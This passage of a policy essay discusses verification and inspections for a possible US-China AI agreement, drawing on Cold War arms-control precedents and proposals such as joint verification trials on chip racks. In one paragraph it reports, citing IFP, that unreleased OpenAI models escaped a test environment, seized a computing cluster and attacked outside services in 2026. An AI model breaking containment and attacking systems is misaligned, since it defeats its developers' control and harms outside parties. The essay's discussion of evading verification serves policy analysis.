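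A country that is behind in AI also has reasons to refuse inspections. They could reveal how few advanced chips it has, or which ones were smuggled in. China's secrecy about its nuclear weapons probably serves a similar purpose, since an enemy that doesn't know how many it has cannot be confident of destroying them all. But Chinese companies that publish their models' weights have already given away what an American company would guard most closely, so they would mainly be protecting their training methods and plans.

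Within the United States, inspections would benefit the whole country, but much of the burden would fall on the companies. They would have to clear out sensitive rooms, escort the inspectors and risk losing a method worth billions of dollars. Compensation like that in the chemical weapons law would help with an identifiable loss, but a company would struggle to prove that a Chinese competitor's improvement came from what an inspector remembered. Each company would also want its rivals to face the same inspections. One of IFP's criteria for policy is that it should not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.

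### Doubt and warning

Opponents of an agreement could call any remaining uncertainty a failure and, as Daley warns, demand ever more access. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, faced this problem in 1988. Gottemoeller quotes him telling senators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but that the INF Treaty's layers of procedures were good enough. He had spent part of the previous week settling nine technical details of the inspections with the Soviet foreign minister.

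Shultz had an easier case to make than an American official would have today. He was defending a total ban on large missiles, negotiated by a president whom few senators could accuse of being soft on Moscow. In 1999, opponents of the comprehensive test ban argued that small tests might escape detection, and the Senate rejected the treaty. An AI agreement would be more like the test ban, since a country could carry out a forbidden training run at hidden sites with a tiny share of the world's chips.

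Inspectors can be valuable even if they never find a violation, because a host that wants to cheat openly must first expel them, and the other government would then know at once that something had changed. The warning may be short, though, since a site with 100,000 chips needs only about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is long enough for the rival to resume its own work or impose sanctions, but perhaps not to negotiate. A host may also expel inspectors for another reason, as Iran says it has, and the rival would have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

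### Would a shock change minds?

An AI Frontiers article argues that the political will for inspections could appear very quickly. AI might cause mass unemployment, help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or escape its developers' control. Any of these would create turmoil in both countries, regardless of whose model was responsible. If the United States then slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspections, China would have a strong incentive to accept. The article points to the late 1980s, when Washington and Moscow realized that they both needed to disarm.

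That change followed years of negotiation and a new Soviet leader, so it is weak evidence of what a sudden shock would do. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer comparison. Within ten months of nearly going to war, the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Neither step required inspectors. Even after the crisis, they could not agree on the number of inspection visits, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States asking for seven.

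The events of 2026 have followed a similar course on a smaller scale. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. By the end of September the United States and China had agreed on their own emergency channel, but not on any limits or inspections. These incidents did far less harm than many people fear from AI, so a catastrophe might still have a larger effect on the two governments.

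Whether an AI disaster led to inspections would depend largely on whom people blamed. Bessent already says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and calls American technological leadership the best defense. If a disaster involved a Chinese model, Washington might respond with sanctions and a faster race. A disaster that frightened both countries would be more likely to lead to inspections, especially if neither government could plausibly accuse the other.

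Even then, the two governments would need an agreement ready to sign. Hercules took about seven months to prepare for Soviet inspectors, who did not have to examine computers. IFP worries that a frightened public could otherwise push politicians into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. This is a good reason to work on inspections before there is demand for them.

### Smaller first steps

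Several proposals would let the two countries prepare without admitting inspectors to a frontier laboratory.

| Step | Who supports it | Foreign access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments | None |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent | None |
| Preparing verification measures in the AI dialogue | IFP | None at first |
| Building a fully verifiable data center | IFP | None at first |
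| A data center in a third country that both sides guard | Harack and colleagues | Joint access to a neutral site |

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If they exchanged reports of real accidents, each side would also learn whether the other's reports turn out to be true. But each side would choose which incidents to report, so the exchange would be poor preparation for admitting inspectors.

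*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, cites the American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for a joint experiment. A 1974 treaty had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Americans wanted to lower a sensing cable into the ground near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. The two governments agreed on detailed measurement rules and ratified the treaty in 1990.

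Amodo, a hardware engineering company, builds verification equipment, so it would benefit from such a program. It is assembling a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to record data and recompute samples of the work. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

The two governments could adapt this into a low-stakes trial. Each could set up a rack of chips that used only public models and data, hide some forbidden training among the permitted work, and invite the other's specialists to find it. Neither would expose a company's secrets, and both would learn how often the equipment missed a violation or raised a false alarm. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because each side might hold back its best methods of evasion.

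Exchange visits can begin even earlier, but the host can easily control what visitors see. In October 1987 the Soviet Union invited foreign diplomats and experts to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany, and the following month a Soviet delegation visited an American depot in Utah. The visits helped the negotiations that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union was then secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, and did not show them at Shikhany.
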